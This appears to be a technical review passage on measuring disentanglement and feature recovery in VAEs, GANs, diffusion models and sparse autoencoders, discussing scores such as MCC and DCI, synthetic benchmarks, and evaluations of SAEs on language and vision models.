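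Factors can also determine one another exactly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where temperature determines resistance, and voltage equals current times resistance. When one factor was the cube of another, DCI disentanglement fell below 1 even for a perfect code. The decision trees could predict either factor from either latent, so they divided the importance between the two latents. A linear model would have avoided this problem.

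A code loses no information when it leaves out a factor that another factor determines. R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in this case, as they should. MCC also stayed at 1, but only because it doesn't count factors without a paired latent. It was still 1 when the code kept just one of ten independent factors.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the DCI disentanglement score should approach 1 with enough data when the omitted factors are independent, but they report a steady decline in their experiment. This may be because common decision-tree software scales the importances for each factor to add up to one, even if the latents cannot predict that factor at all.

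None of the scores reflected the fact that a code containing current and resistance does not also need voltage. Joshi and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but that seems too strong for R². A model that could multiply two latents would predict voltage perfectly, so the prediction models they used probably caused the failure.

Extra latents cause further scoring errors. When several latents jointly encoded each factor, as with the sine and cosine of an angle, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors to 0.65 with ten times as many. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. But when the latents were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many, even though every latent was still a mixture.

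Small samples can make even random latents look meaningful. MCC searches many latents for the best match to each factor, and some will correlate with it by chance. With m latents and n examples, the best chance correlation is roughly

√(2 log m / n).

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many latents as examples. They consider MCC unreliable when the ratio of latents to examples, m/n, exceeds about 0.1. This rule seems too simple, because their formula depends on log m rather than m. They calculate its values for ten latents, so a ratio of one half means 20 examples. With 4,096 latents and 400 examples, the ratio is about ten, but the formula gives an MCC of only 0.20. Their other suggestion, to score random latents with the same numbers of latents, factors and examples, is more useful because it directly measures how high noise scores. R² stayed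 close to zero for noise, but in some other tests R² and DCI needed at least 500 examples to give stable results.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC, R² and DCI are all reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many latents as factors, and the sample is large enough. When there are more latents than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing the results with those of a code that has one latent per factor. Their experiments exclude discrete factors and encoders with random noise, so the advice may not apply directly to VAEs trained on datasets such as dSprites.

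### The need for true factors

All of these scores require the true factors. MIG, Modularity, DCI, SAP and MCC need the factors' values for many inputs, and the intervention scores also need data in which an experimenter can hold factors fixed. Locatello and colleagues found that rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100. They also tested whether quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or total correlation, could replace the scores, and found no consistent relationship between these quantities and the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues note that very few scores work without the true factors.

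The labels also determine which factors are scored. In the circuit example, temperature and current are enough to calculate resistance and voltage, but a latent that encodes voltage is also legitimate. Joshi and colleagues point out that the representation alone cannot determine which list of factors to use. An incomplete list can also hide mixing. If a latent combines colour with lighting and nobody recorded the lighting, the latent may appear to encode colour alone.

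## Experiments in which the true factors are known

Disentanglement scores require the true factors, so researchers mostly test their methods on data they made themselves, either images rendered from chosen factor values or activations built from chosen feature directions.

### The picture datasets

dSprites varies the shape, size, orientation and two position coordinates of a white figure. Shapes3D contains 480,000 pictures of a coloured object in a room, one for each combination of ten floor hues, ten wall hues, ten object hues, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen viewing angles. Cars3D is much smaller, with 17,568 pictures of 183 cars seen from 4 elevations and 24 directions. These counts come from *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), whose experiments still follow the protocol that Locatello and colleagues set in 2019.

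MPI3D shows a robot arm with an object. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) lists seven factors, including the object's colour, the camera height and the position of the arm, with 1,036,800 combinations. Some versions of MPI3D are computer renderings, but Locatello and colleagues used photographs of a real arm.

In the standard versions of these datasets, the factors are statistically independent, which suits methods that look for independent latents.

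### Fourteen thousand autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues trained 14,400 models: six kinds of VAE on eight datasets, with six regularization strengths and 50 seeds for each combination. The regularization strength is the weight on a method's extra penalty, such as β in β-VAE. All the models had the same network architecture, and the researchers chose the strengths before seeing any results.

Three of the datasets were harder variants of dSprites, with random colours, a noisy background or patches of *The Scream*. The models learned to ignore the noisy background, but on the *Scream* variant they failed to capture the shape.

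Stronger penalties generally made the sampled latents less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually use the encoder's means, without the noise, as the representation, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE these means became more correlated as the penalty grew. Noise can hide this correlation in the samples. For example, if the means of two latents have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and independent noise raises each latent's variance to 1, the sampled latents have a correlation of only 0.09. Their total correlation is 0.004, compared with 0.83 for the means.

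The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the other 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. These shares depend on the experiment's design, and a narrower range of strengths would probably have increased the seed's share.

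Without labels, one cannot tell which runs were lucky. One could instead find good settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them on an unlabelled one. When Locatello and colleagues tried this, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 59.6% of trials if the same score was used to choose and judge them. When the score changed as well as the dataset, the figure was 52.7%, close to chance. Good settings carried over consistently only from dSprites to its coloured variant.

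### Whether separated factors help later learning

A common argument for disentanglement is that it lets later models learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code. They divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a code that needs few examples should have a ratio near 1. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

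The ratio is an imperfect measure, since some AnnealedVAE models scored well on the *Scream* variant because their accuracy was poor with either number of examples. There was an exception on Shapes3D, where codes with higher DCI disentanglement or MIG needed fewer examples if the classifier used boosted decision trees. This makes sense because a tree splits the data on one latent at a time, whereas a linear classifier can combine latents and so undo a rotation.

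On Shapes3D and the dSprites variants, codes with higher scores tended to give more accurate predictions overall. But the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, which would produce the same pattern.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge limits to their negative result. Few of their models separated the factors well, so better codes might have shown a benefit. They also cite two studies in which disentanglement helped. In one, models needed fewer examples to solve abstract visual puzzles. In the other, disentanglement helped limit the influence of an unobserved sensitive attribute on predictions. How a code stores its information seems to matter more for these two tasks than for predicting the factors.

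### Newer methods on the same pictures

Recent methods score higher on these datasets. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports DCI scores 15.7–21.4% above the next-best method on Shapes3D and MPI3D. It also reports a separate latent representation for each of the six factors in Shapes3D.

Some methods also depend less on the random seed. *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares VAEs with entropy-ordered flows, which are invertible networks that rank their coordinates by entropy. On Shapes3D, the flow's FactorVAE score was about as high on average as β-VAE's but varied far less between runs (0.80 ± 0.01 compared with 0.83 ± 0.15).

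The ranking of methods still depends on the score. The flow had the highest DCI on Shapes3D, at 0.52 compared with 0.42 for β-TCVAE, but three VAEs had a higher MIG because the flow spread each hue over two coordinates. The best setting also differed between datasets, so choosing one without labels remains difficult. The setting that did well on Shapes3D gave a MIG of 0.14 ± 0.10 on dSprites, where a value ten times smaller matched the best VAE.

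Allowing more latents than factors can have a similar effect on the scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) increased the number of components in its code from 10 to 30. On Shapes3D, the factors remained just as predictable, but DCI completeness fell, which suggests that the information about each factor was spread over more components.

### Training on correlated factors

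Real factors are often correlated, as foot length and height are in people. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to see what happens in such cases. They took three standard datasets and made two factors vary together, such as object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D. They drew the values of the pair with probability proportional to

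exp[−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²],

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. With σ = 0.2, in units of the factors' range, a picture combining the smallest object with the largest angle was about 270,000 times rarer than one in which the two matched. With σ = 0.7, it was about 2.8 times rarer.

The VAEs did not separate the two correlated factors. On the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D, even the model with the highest DCI score among 180 had two latents that each mixed size and angle. One encoded the trend linking size and angle, and the other encoded departures from that trend.

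One would expect this from the training objective. Suppose colour c and size s are standard normals with a correlation of 0.9. The mixtures (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 are independent, with variances 1.9 and 0.1, so a decoder can rescale them and match the VAE's prior exactly. Separate latents for colour and size would not match it, because the prior would assign too much probability to rare combinations. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that a model with independent latents can match the distribution of data with correlated factors only if it mixes the factors.

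They varied only one pair at a time, with a simple linear relationship. More complicated correlations might affect the codes differently.

### Supplying some information

Theory suggests that partial information about the factors can help where adding another penalty cannot. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied three kinds of partial information: labels for only some factors, pairs of pictures that share a factor's value, and records of which picture in a pair has more of some factor. Their experiments agreed with their theory about what each kind could and could not guarantee.

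In 2020, Locatello and colleagues proposed Ada-GVAE, a method that learns from pairs of pictures that differ in some of their factors. Nobody has to record which ones. The method compares the encoder's distributions for the two pictures, one latent at a time. It treats the latents that differ most as changed and averages the others, so that both pictures share values for them. This made disentanglement easier on the standard datasets, where factors are independent.

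Träuble and colleagues report that training on pairs also resolved the mixing caused by correlated factors. Another remedy was to train without labels and then use a few labels to realign the mixed latents. A few can be enough because the model has already learned most of the code.

Suitable pairs are not always available, though. In research on fairness, nobody can change a person's sex or race and photograph them again.

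### New combinations of familiar factors

Disentanglement should also help a model handle new combinations of factor values. If a model has separate latents for colour and shape, and has seen red cubes and blue spheres, it should be able to draw a red sphere. The usual test removes some combinations from the training data but keeps every individual value.

Removing combinations for such tests can also make a value rarer. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes a dSprites test in which squares would have appeared half as often as the other shapes. Poor results for squares could then reflect their rarity rather than a difficulty with new combinations.

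Evidence on whether models can generalize to new combinations of factors is mixed. Träuble and colleagues found that VAEs trained on correlated factors could still produce combinations outside the training data, although they judged this by looking at the images. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), networks often failed on new combinations even when given perfectly disentangled latents, because the layers of an ordinary convolutional decoder gradually mixed the factors again. The paper proposes designing the decoder or the training data so that the network has to render the effect of each latent separately.

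Some combinations are harder than others. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that almost no architecture could handle new pairings of shape and size on any dataset with both. In tests on MPI3D, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a wider range of combinations helped an image classifier recognise new ones, but training on more pictures of the same few combinations did not.

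### Sparse autoencoders with the wrong sparsity

Elhage and colleagues applied this kind of experiment to superposition in 2022 by training toy networks on features they had chosen. Later researchers generated activations without a network, by adding together known feature directions. They then trained SAEs on these activations and checked whether the atoms matched the directions.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used this approach to study L0, the average number of active latents, which researchers often treat as a free choice. Its smallest example had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When another SAE started from the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away, and the atoms for the other four features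 each gained a positive component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, their atoms gained a negative component of it.

An SAE with too few active latents lowers its reconstruction error by mixing features that occur together. Suppose feature g is present on 80% of the inputs that contain f, both have a strength of 1, and the SAE can use only one latent. An atom equal to f leaves an average squared error of 0.8. An atom halfway between f and g reduces it to 0.1.

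A larger example had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and here they would reject the correct dictionary on that basis.

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed atoms, but many others were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every atom. Starting too high was also easier to fix. The SAE recovered the features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many atoms remained wrong when L0 was raised from 2 to 11.

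Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the atoms overlapped least, on average, at the correct L0. This overlap can be measured without knowing the features. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way was close to the one at which small groups of latents best predicted labelled concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The agreement on Gemma is encouraging, but it does not show that the SAE recovered the model's features at that L0, since nobody knows what those features are.

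### Good reconstruction without recovery

Even with the right L0, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

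When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs must have failed in training.

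When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages somewhat overstate the failure, because they count rare and common features equally. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE could therefore miss most features and still represent much of what is active on a typical input. But it would be poor at finding rare features, which may be the ones a researcher wants.

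### A larger synthetic benchmark

Independent features with random directions are a crude model of language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a more realistic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are active at a time. Many features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, a general feature such as "dog", is active. Features with the same parent cannot be active together, and features across the whole set have weaker correlations.

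The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of the SAEs used on language models. Each latent served as a detector for the feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Logistic regression, trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.97. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than any SAE did.

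Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively badly. Matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because it exploited accidental overlaps between them. A more thorough encoder therefore gives training more ways to reconstruct activations with the wrong atoms.

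Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark. The table shows the variance explained and the average similarity between true features and their closest atoms, for SAEs with 20 or 100 active latents.

| SAE | 20 active: variance explained | similarity | 100 active: variance explained | similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
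| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Here Matryoshka came last, but in the *SynthSAEBench* experiments it recovered features better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two sets of experiments used different training settings and scores, and either difference might explain the reversal. So even when the true features are known, it isn't clear which design recovers them best. All four designs did better with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true number was about 34. This fits the finding that having too few active latents does more harm than having too many.

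### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers cannot check an SAE's atoms against the true features of a real language model, but they can compare a trained SAE with one that had little chance to learn those features. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of restricted SAE. The first had fixed random atoms and an encoder trained as usual. The second had a fixed random encoder and learned only its atoms and activation thresholds. The third could adjust its atoms, but each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

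The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Prediction" is how accurately a single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing would give 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Prediction | Editing |
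|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Atoms near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The restricted SAEs could also look interpretable. When a language model used written descriptions of latents to predict which passages would activate them, it was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose atoms stayed near their random initial values. With nearly 74,000 latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

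Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Across both models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better at prediction in 21 and at editing in 20. No baseline came close on every measure. The SAE with random atoms was good at prediction but poor at editing, while the one with atoms kept near their random starting values showed the opposite pattern.

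The baselines are also only partly random, because each learned part of its structure. The SAE with random atoms could learn when to activate each latent, which is all that prediction tests. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction, so atoms held to that minimum can still change substantially during training. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to the perpendicular feature to about 0.31. With this stricter limit, prediction fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom allowed by the looser limit doesn't explain most of the baseline's performance.

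Editing scores from the other locations are not very informative. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in Llama 3 8B and in a later layer of Gemma. When edits have so little effect, a random SAE can easily score close to a trained one.

The experiment still shows that good results on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has recovered features unless a restricted SAE does clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues recommend this comparison for any new design and present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not of SAEs in general.

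### From planted features to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their synthetic benchmark as a minimum standard. Its features are directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument depends on the synthetic data being easier than real activations in every respect, which they may not be. A trained network could reduce interference between features that often occur together by the way it arranges them, whereas the benchmark assigns directions without regard to co-occurrence. The researchers also had to guess the number of features and the strength of their correlations, because nobody knows these for a language model.

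A method that succeeds on a benchmark made of directions may still fail on real networks, which may represent some features as curves or regions. Success on image benchmarks may not transfer either, as Zietlow and colleagues showed with their altered version of Shapes3D.

TopK illustrates how hard it is to check whether a synthetic result carries over to a real model. It recovered planted features far better than the other designs, but on Gemma 2 2B the gap between its partly random and fully trained versions was about as small as for other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data, but this doesn't follow. By their own argument, the measures available on real activations can't be used to tell which SAE has found the true features, so TopK may still have recovered more of them in Gemma.

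Synthetic data can help test those measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the planted features of SynthSAEBench and checks whether scores designed for real language models, such as prediction from a few latents, increase when the SAEs recover those features better and decrease when they recover them worse. A score that failed this test would be hard to trust on a real model.

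## Factors found in image models trained on natural pictures

Nobody has a full list of the factors behind ordinary photographs, so researchers cannot score a method against the true factors as they can on dSprites. They look for weaker signs of success instead, such as an edit that changes only one property, a latent that people can name, or a match with what vision scientists already know about images.

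### InfoGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. This training does not push the generator to keep properties separate, so one noise variable may affect the whole picture. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) added a few code variables, c, to the noise and also trained the generator to make pictures from which c can be inferred.

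The reward is the mutual information between c and the picture x. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each code given the picture, so another network learns an estimate, Q(c|x). Alongside the usual contest, training maximises

E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c),

which can never exceed the true mutual information. If c has ten equally likely values, H(c) is log 10, or about 2.30. The reward is then 2.20 if Q always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, and 0 if Q can only guess.

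On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the reward quickly reached 2.30. Each value of a ten-way code mostly produced one digit, and matching values to digits gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. Two continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width. On photographs of celebrities, codes captured hairstyle, glasses and emotion. Chen and colleagues judged most of these results by changing one code at a time and looking at the pictures.

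The reward ensures that the codes affect the picture, but it doesn't determine which property each one controls. A ten-way code for stroke thickness could also have earned a reward of 2.30. Using ten values probably helped the code capture digit identity, as did whatever makes that property easy for a generator to learn.

### Editing directions in finished generators

Later researchers searched for directions in pretrained GANs. The input noise usually varies equally in every direction, so its variation doesn't show which directions to choose. StyleGAN first converts its noise into a vector w that varies more in some directions than in others. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) sampled many of these vectors, applied principal component analysis (PCA), and edited pictures by moving w along the principal directions.

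GANSpace applied PCA to w, the 512-dimensional latent vector that StyleGAN feeds into every layer. In a model trained on cats, fixing the first eight principal coordinates and randomising the rest kept the pose roughly the same while the cat and background changed. When eight random directions were fixed instead, almost everything changed. PCA had therefore separated pose from appearance, but single components could still mix factors. In a model of faces, one component changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it to only the first three layers rotated the head with less effect on gender.

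Some edits still changed a second property. Turning a dog often opened its mouth, and making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained these correlations. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) also found that GANSpace's edits could be highly entangled, and that independent component analysis gave less entangled ones.

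Labels offer a more direct route. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces with and without a given attribute, such as "old". The direction n perpendicular to this boundary is then the editing direction. If the directions for two attributes overlap, editing one changes the other. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) removes the overlap by using

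n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

to edit the first attribute. With directions of length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, a step of length 1 along the corrected direction moves the face 0.8 along n₁ and leaves its position along n₂ unchanged. The correction fails if both attributes share one direction. It also requires someone to choose and label the attributes, so it cannot reveal a factor that nobody thought of.

### Directions and dictionaries in diffusion models

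Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for generating pictures from text, start with noise and remove it, usually over many steps. Many of them remove the noise with a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it. Early searches focused on the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point, called h-space. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), adding a suitable vector there makes a face smile. These activations determine most, but not all, of the picture's content. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an earlier search that used no labels. That search looked for the changes to a noisy picture that affected the h-space activations the most, and averaged those changes over many pictures.

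Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate a picture in one step. The text prompt enters the model's U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. The researchers chose the four blocks with the most effect on the picture and trained dictionaries on the vectors that each block adds to the residual stream. Each picture provides a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per block, so 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors per block. Each latent has a value at every grid position, so researchers can see where in the picture it is active. They can also add its atom to a chosen region.

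Surkov and colleagues tested the latents with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the animal described was a pig or a bunny. They generated both pictures from the same noise, then regenerated one while subtracting latents active on its animal and adding latents active on the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, this brought the picture closer to the other prompt than editing neurons or whole activation vectors did, for the same amount of change to the image. The exception was deletion, where the unwanted object often moved elsewhere.

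The blocks also seemed to have different roles. Manual edits suggested that one block set the composition, another added details, and a third filled in colour and style. Edits based on the prompt pairs supported the last two roles but rarely selected latents from the composition block. The role of the fourth block remained unclear.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a one-step model cannot show how concepts develop during denoising. *Revelio* (2024) therefore trains SAEs at different layers and steps, and *SAeUron* (2025) uses activations from every step of Stable Diffusion. *SAeUron* removes a concept by multiplying the concept's latents by a negative number. Training at every step may not always be necessary, since Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries also reconstructed activations well throughout a 20-step run of the original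 SDXL model. *CASL* (2026) instead uses supervision to align latents with concepts that people have already defined, so agreement with those concepts is partly a result of the training.

Some newer diffusion models replace the U-Net with a transformer. *TIDE* (2025) trains a separate SAE for each chosen layer of one such model, PixArt. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains 150 SAEs on two others. One of these SAEs explained 99.97% of the variance, although only 1.5% of its latents had been active over the last 256,000 training tokens.

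Xu and colleagues also looked for the latent that best matched a written request. For each latent, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, and averaged their representations in SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in the same space. They picked the latent whose average was closest to the request. Searching for "red dress" could return a latent for dresses, so they also tried subtracting the representation of "dress". This gave stronger edits with every dictionary they tested.

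Success was measured by how much closer the edited region came to the request. The reference edit applied the full difference between the activations for the original picture and those for a picture generated from a prompt describing the change. With the best dictionaries, editing a single latent achieved 78–86% of the reference edit's gain in three generators. But in two of the three, it changed the rest of the picture more than the reference edit did. For SANA-Sprint, the perceptual difference outside the region was 0.166 with the single-latent edit and 0.147 with the reference edit.

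The gains are also somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to select the latents and to score the results, and used the highest-scoring strength in each case. A latent can match a requested property according to SigLIP 2 without being the feature the generator normally uses to produce it.

### Keeping atoms close to the data

Vision encoders represent pictures for tasks such as classification but don't generate them, so researchers cannot simply edit a latent and look at the resulting picture. They rely more on examining the pictures that activate each latent, which is of limited use if another training run gives different latents.

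Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this problem by the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, which was only 0.54 for TopK SAEs on the encoder DINOv2. They proposed making each atom a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA.

Here the rows of A are activations, the rows of D are atoms, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The atoms therefore lie in the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all such averages. With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be too large to train. Fel and colleagues instead grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres C, with a small learned correction Λ:

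D = WC + Λ.

The table compares this relaxed archetypal SAE with other methods on DINOv2. Convex NMF is an older dictionary method that also builds its atoms from the data. Coherence is the largest overlap between any two atoms.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 0.899 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
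| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The archetypal SAE was far more stable than TopK and reconstructed the activations almost as well. However, its coherence of 0.973 means at least two atoms were nearly identical. As the proofs about sparse codes showed, such overlap can make it unclear which latents should be active, even when the dictionary is fixed. The stability score compares only atoms, so it would not reflect this ambiguity.

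The convex hull may also explain less of the stability than it seems to. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations, which normally gives them a mean of zero, so their hull surrounds the origin. It contains a short vector in every direction the data span, so the constraint limits an atom's length without ruling out any of those directions. The starting point may matter more. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that shared their centres would have started with the same dictionary. Repeating the comparison with different centres in each run would help to separate these explanations.

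Fel and colleagues also checked whether the atoms matched directions an image classifier uses. For each class, they found the atom closest to the classifier's weight vector. With 32,000 atoms on the ConvNeXt model, the average similarity was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the best relaxed version. This is a useful external check, but it favours atoms built from averages, because the classifier's weight vector for a class probably points roughly towards the average activation of that class.

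Another test used collages of four objects to measure how well single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, TopK's accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. TopK's result is weaker than it sounds because each dataset had only 9 to 20 possible objects. If all were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time.

Among 16,000 latents for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues picked out one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals and one for barbers but not their customers. They suggest that DINOv2 may use the shadows to judge depth, but the pictures that activate a latent cannot show what the network uses it for.

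### Colour axes in the autoencoders behind image generators

Most current text-to-image models generate the latents of a VAE, whose decoder turns them into a picture. These VAEs are trained mainly for accurate reconstruction, with a β of about 10⁻⁶, so they have little of the regularization that earlier researchers used to separate factors. Their latents form a coarse grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position.

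Colour is a good test because its statistics in natural scenes are well known. Removing the correlations between the responses of the eye's three cone types gives a luminance (brightness) axis and two opponent-colour axes, red–green and blue–yellow. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that five VAEs share a colour subspace aligned with these axes. The five are the VAEs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL (4 channels each), SD3 and FLUX (16 each), and FLUX.2 (32).

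Using encoded patches of uniform colour, Arias and colleagues found opponent colour axes in Stable Diffusion's VAE in 2025, and Pach and colleagues found a subspace organised by hue, saturation and lightness in FLUX's VAE in 2026. Santamaria and colleagues later used natural images. They first added a constant to one latent channel at every position and decoded the result, which shifted the picture's colour in a consistent direction.

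They then approximated the encoder with the matrix that best predicted the latents from a million small image patches. They used singular value decomposition to rank patterns by how strongly this matrix responds to them. In all five models, the leading patterns included some in black and white and others in two pairs of opponent colours.

The approximation was poor for some models. When Santamaria and colleagues fed its latents to the real decoder, it accounted for 68% of the VAE's response in FLUX but only 23% in SDXL, and in SD3 the error was slightly larger than the response. With larger images, it accounted for 58–74% of the response and the colour patterns looked similar, which makes the overall finding more convincing.

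Single channels rarely matched single colour axes. Most shifted the picture's colour along several axes at once, and two channels could both turn it green. To recover separate axes, Santamaria and colleagues changed each channel within seven coloured objects, measured the shifts in lightness and colour, and applied singular value decomposition to them. In the small three-channel autoencoders they trained themselves, however, one channel controlled brightness and the other two followed the opponent axes.

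Rolínek and colleagues argue that diagonal noise turns a VAE's axes towards the principal directions of the data, which would account for this alignment in VAEs. But Santamaria and colleagues also found it in plain autoencoders, which have no such noise, so something else must favour these axes, at least in plain autoencoders.

The colour directions also affect more than colour. Small shifts left edges and textures almost unchanged, but larger ones distorted them. This limits ColorTuning, Santamaria and colleagues' method for giving objects exact colours. On FLUX, it got 81% of colours right on one set of colour codes, compared with 52% for an earlier method, but on a coarser set it got 43% and the earlier method got 48%. These scores are only indirect evidence for the axes, because ColorTuning also puts the nearest colour name in the prompt and trains a small network to choose the size of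 each shift.

Comparing a latent with natural image statistics relies less on human judgement than naming it or deciding whether its edits look good. But the luminance and colour-opponent axes describe the light reaching the eye, not the surfaces and lighting that produced it. A grey wall in bright light and a white wall in shade can have the same luminance, so even a latent that tracks luminance perfectly doesn't separate surface colour from lighting.

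## What is found in the activations of trained language models

Researchers can test a language model's description of what an SAE latent responds to by checking whether the description predicts which new passages activate the latent.

### From texts to a label and a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model and its SAE, and recorded where each latent was active. One latent, for example, responds to the word "buffer". For each latent, they then gave 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it what the passages had in common.

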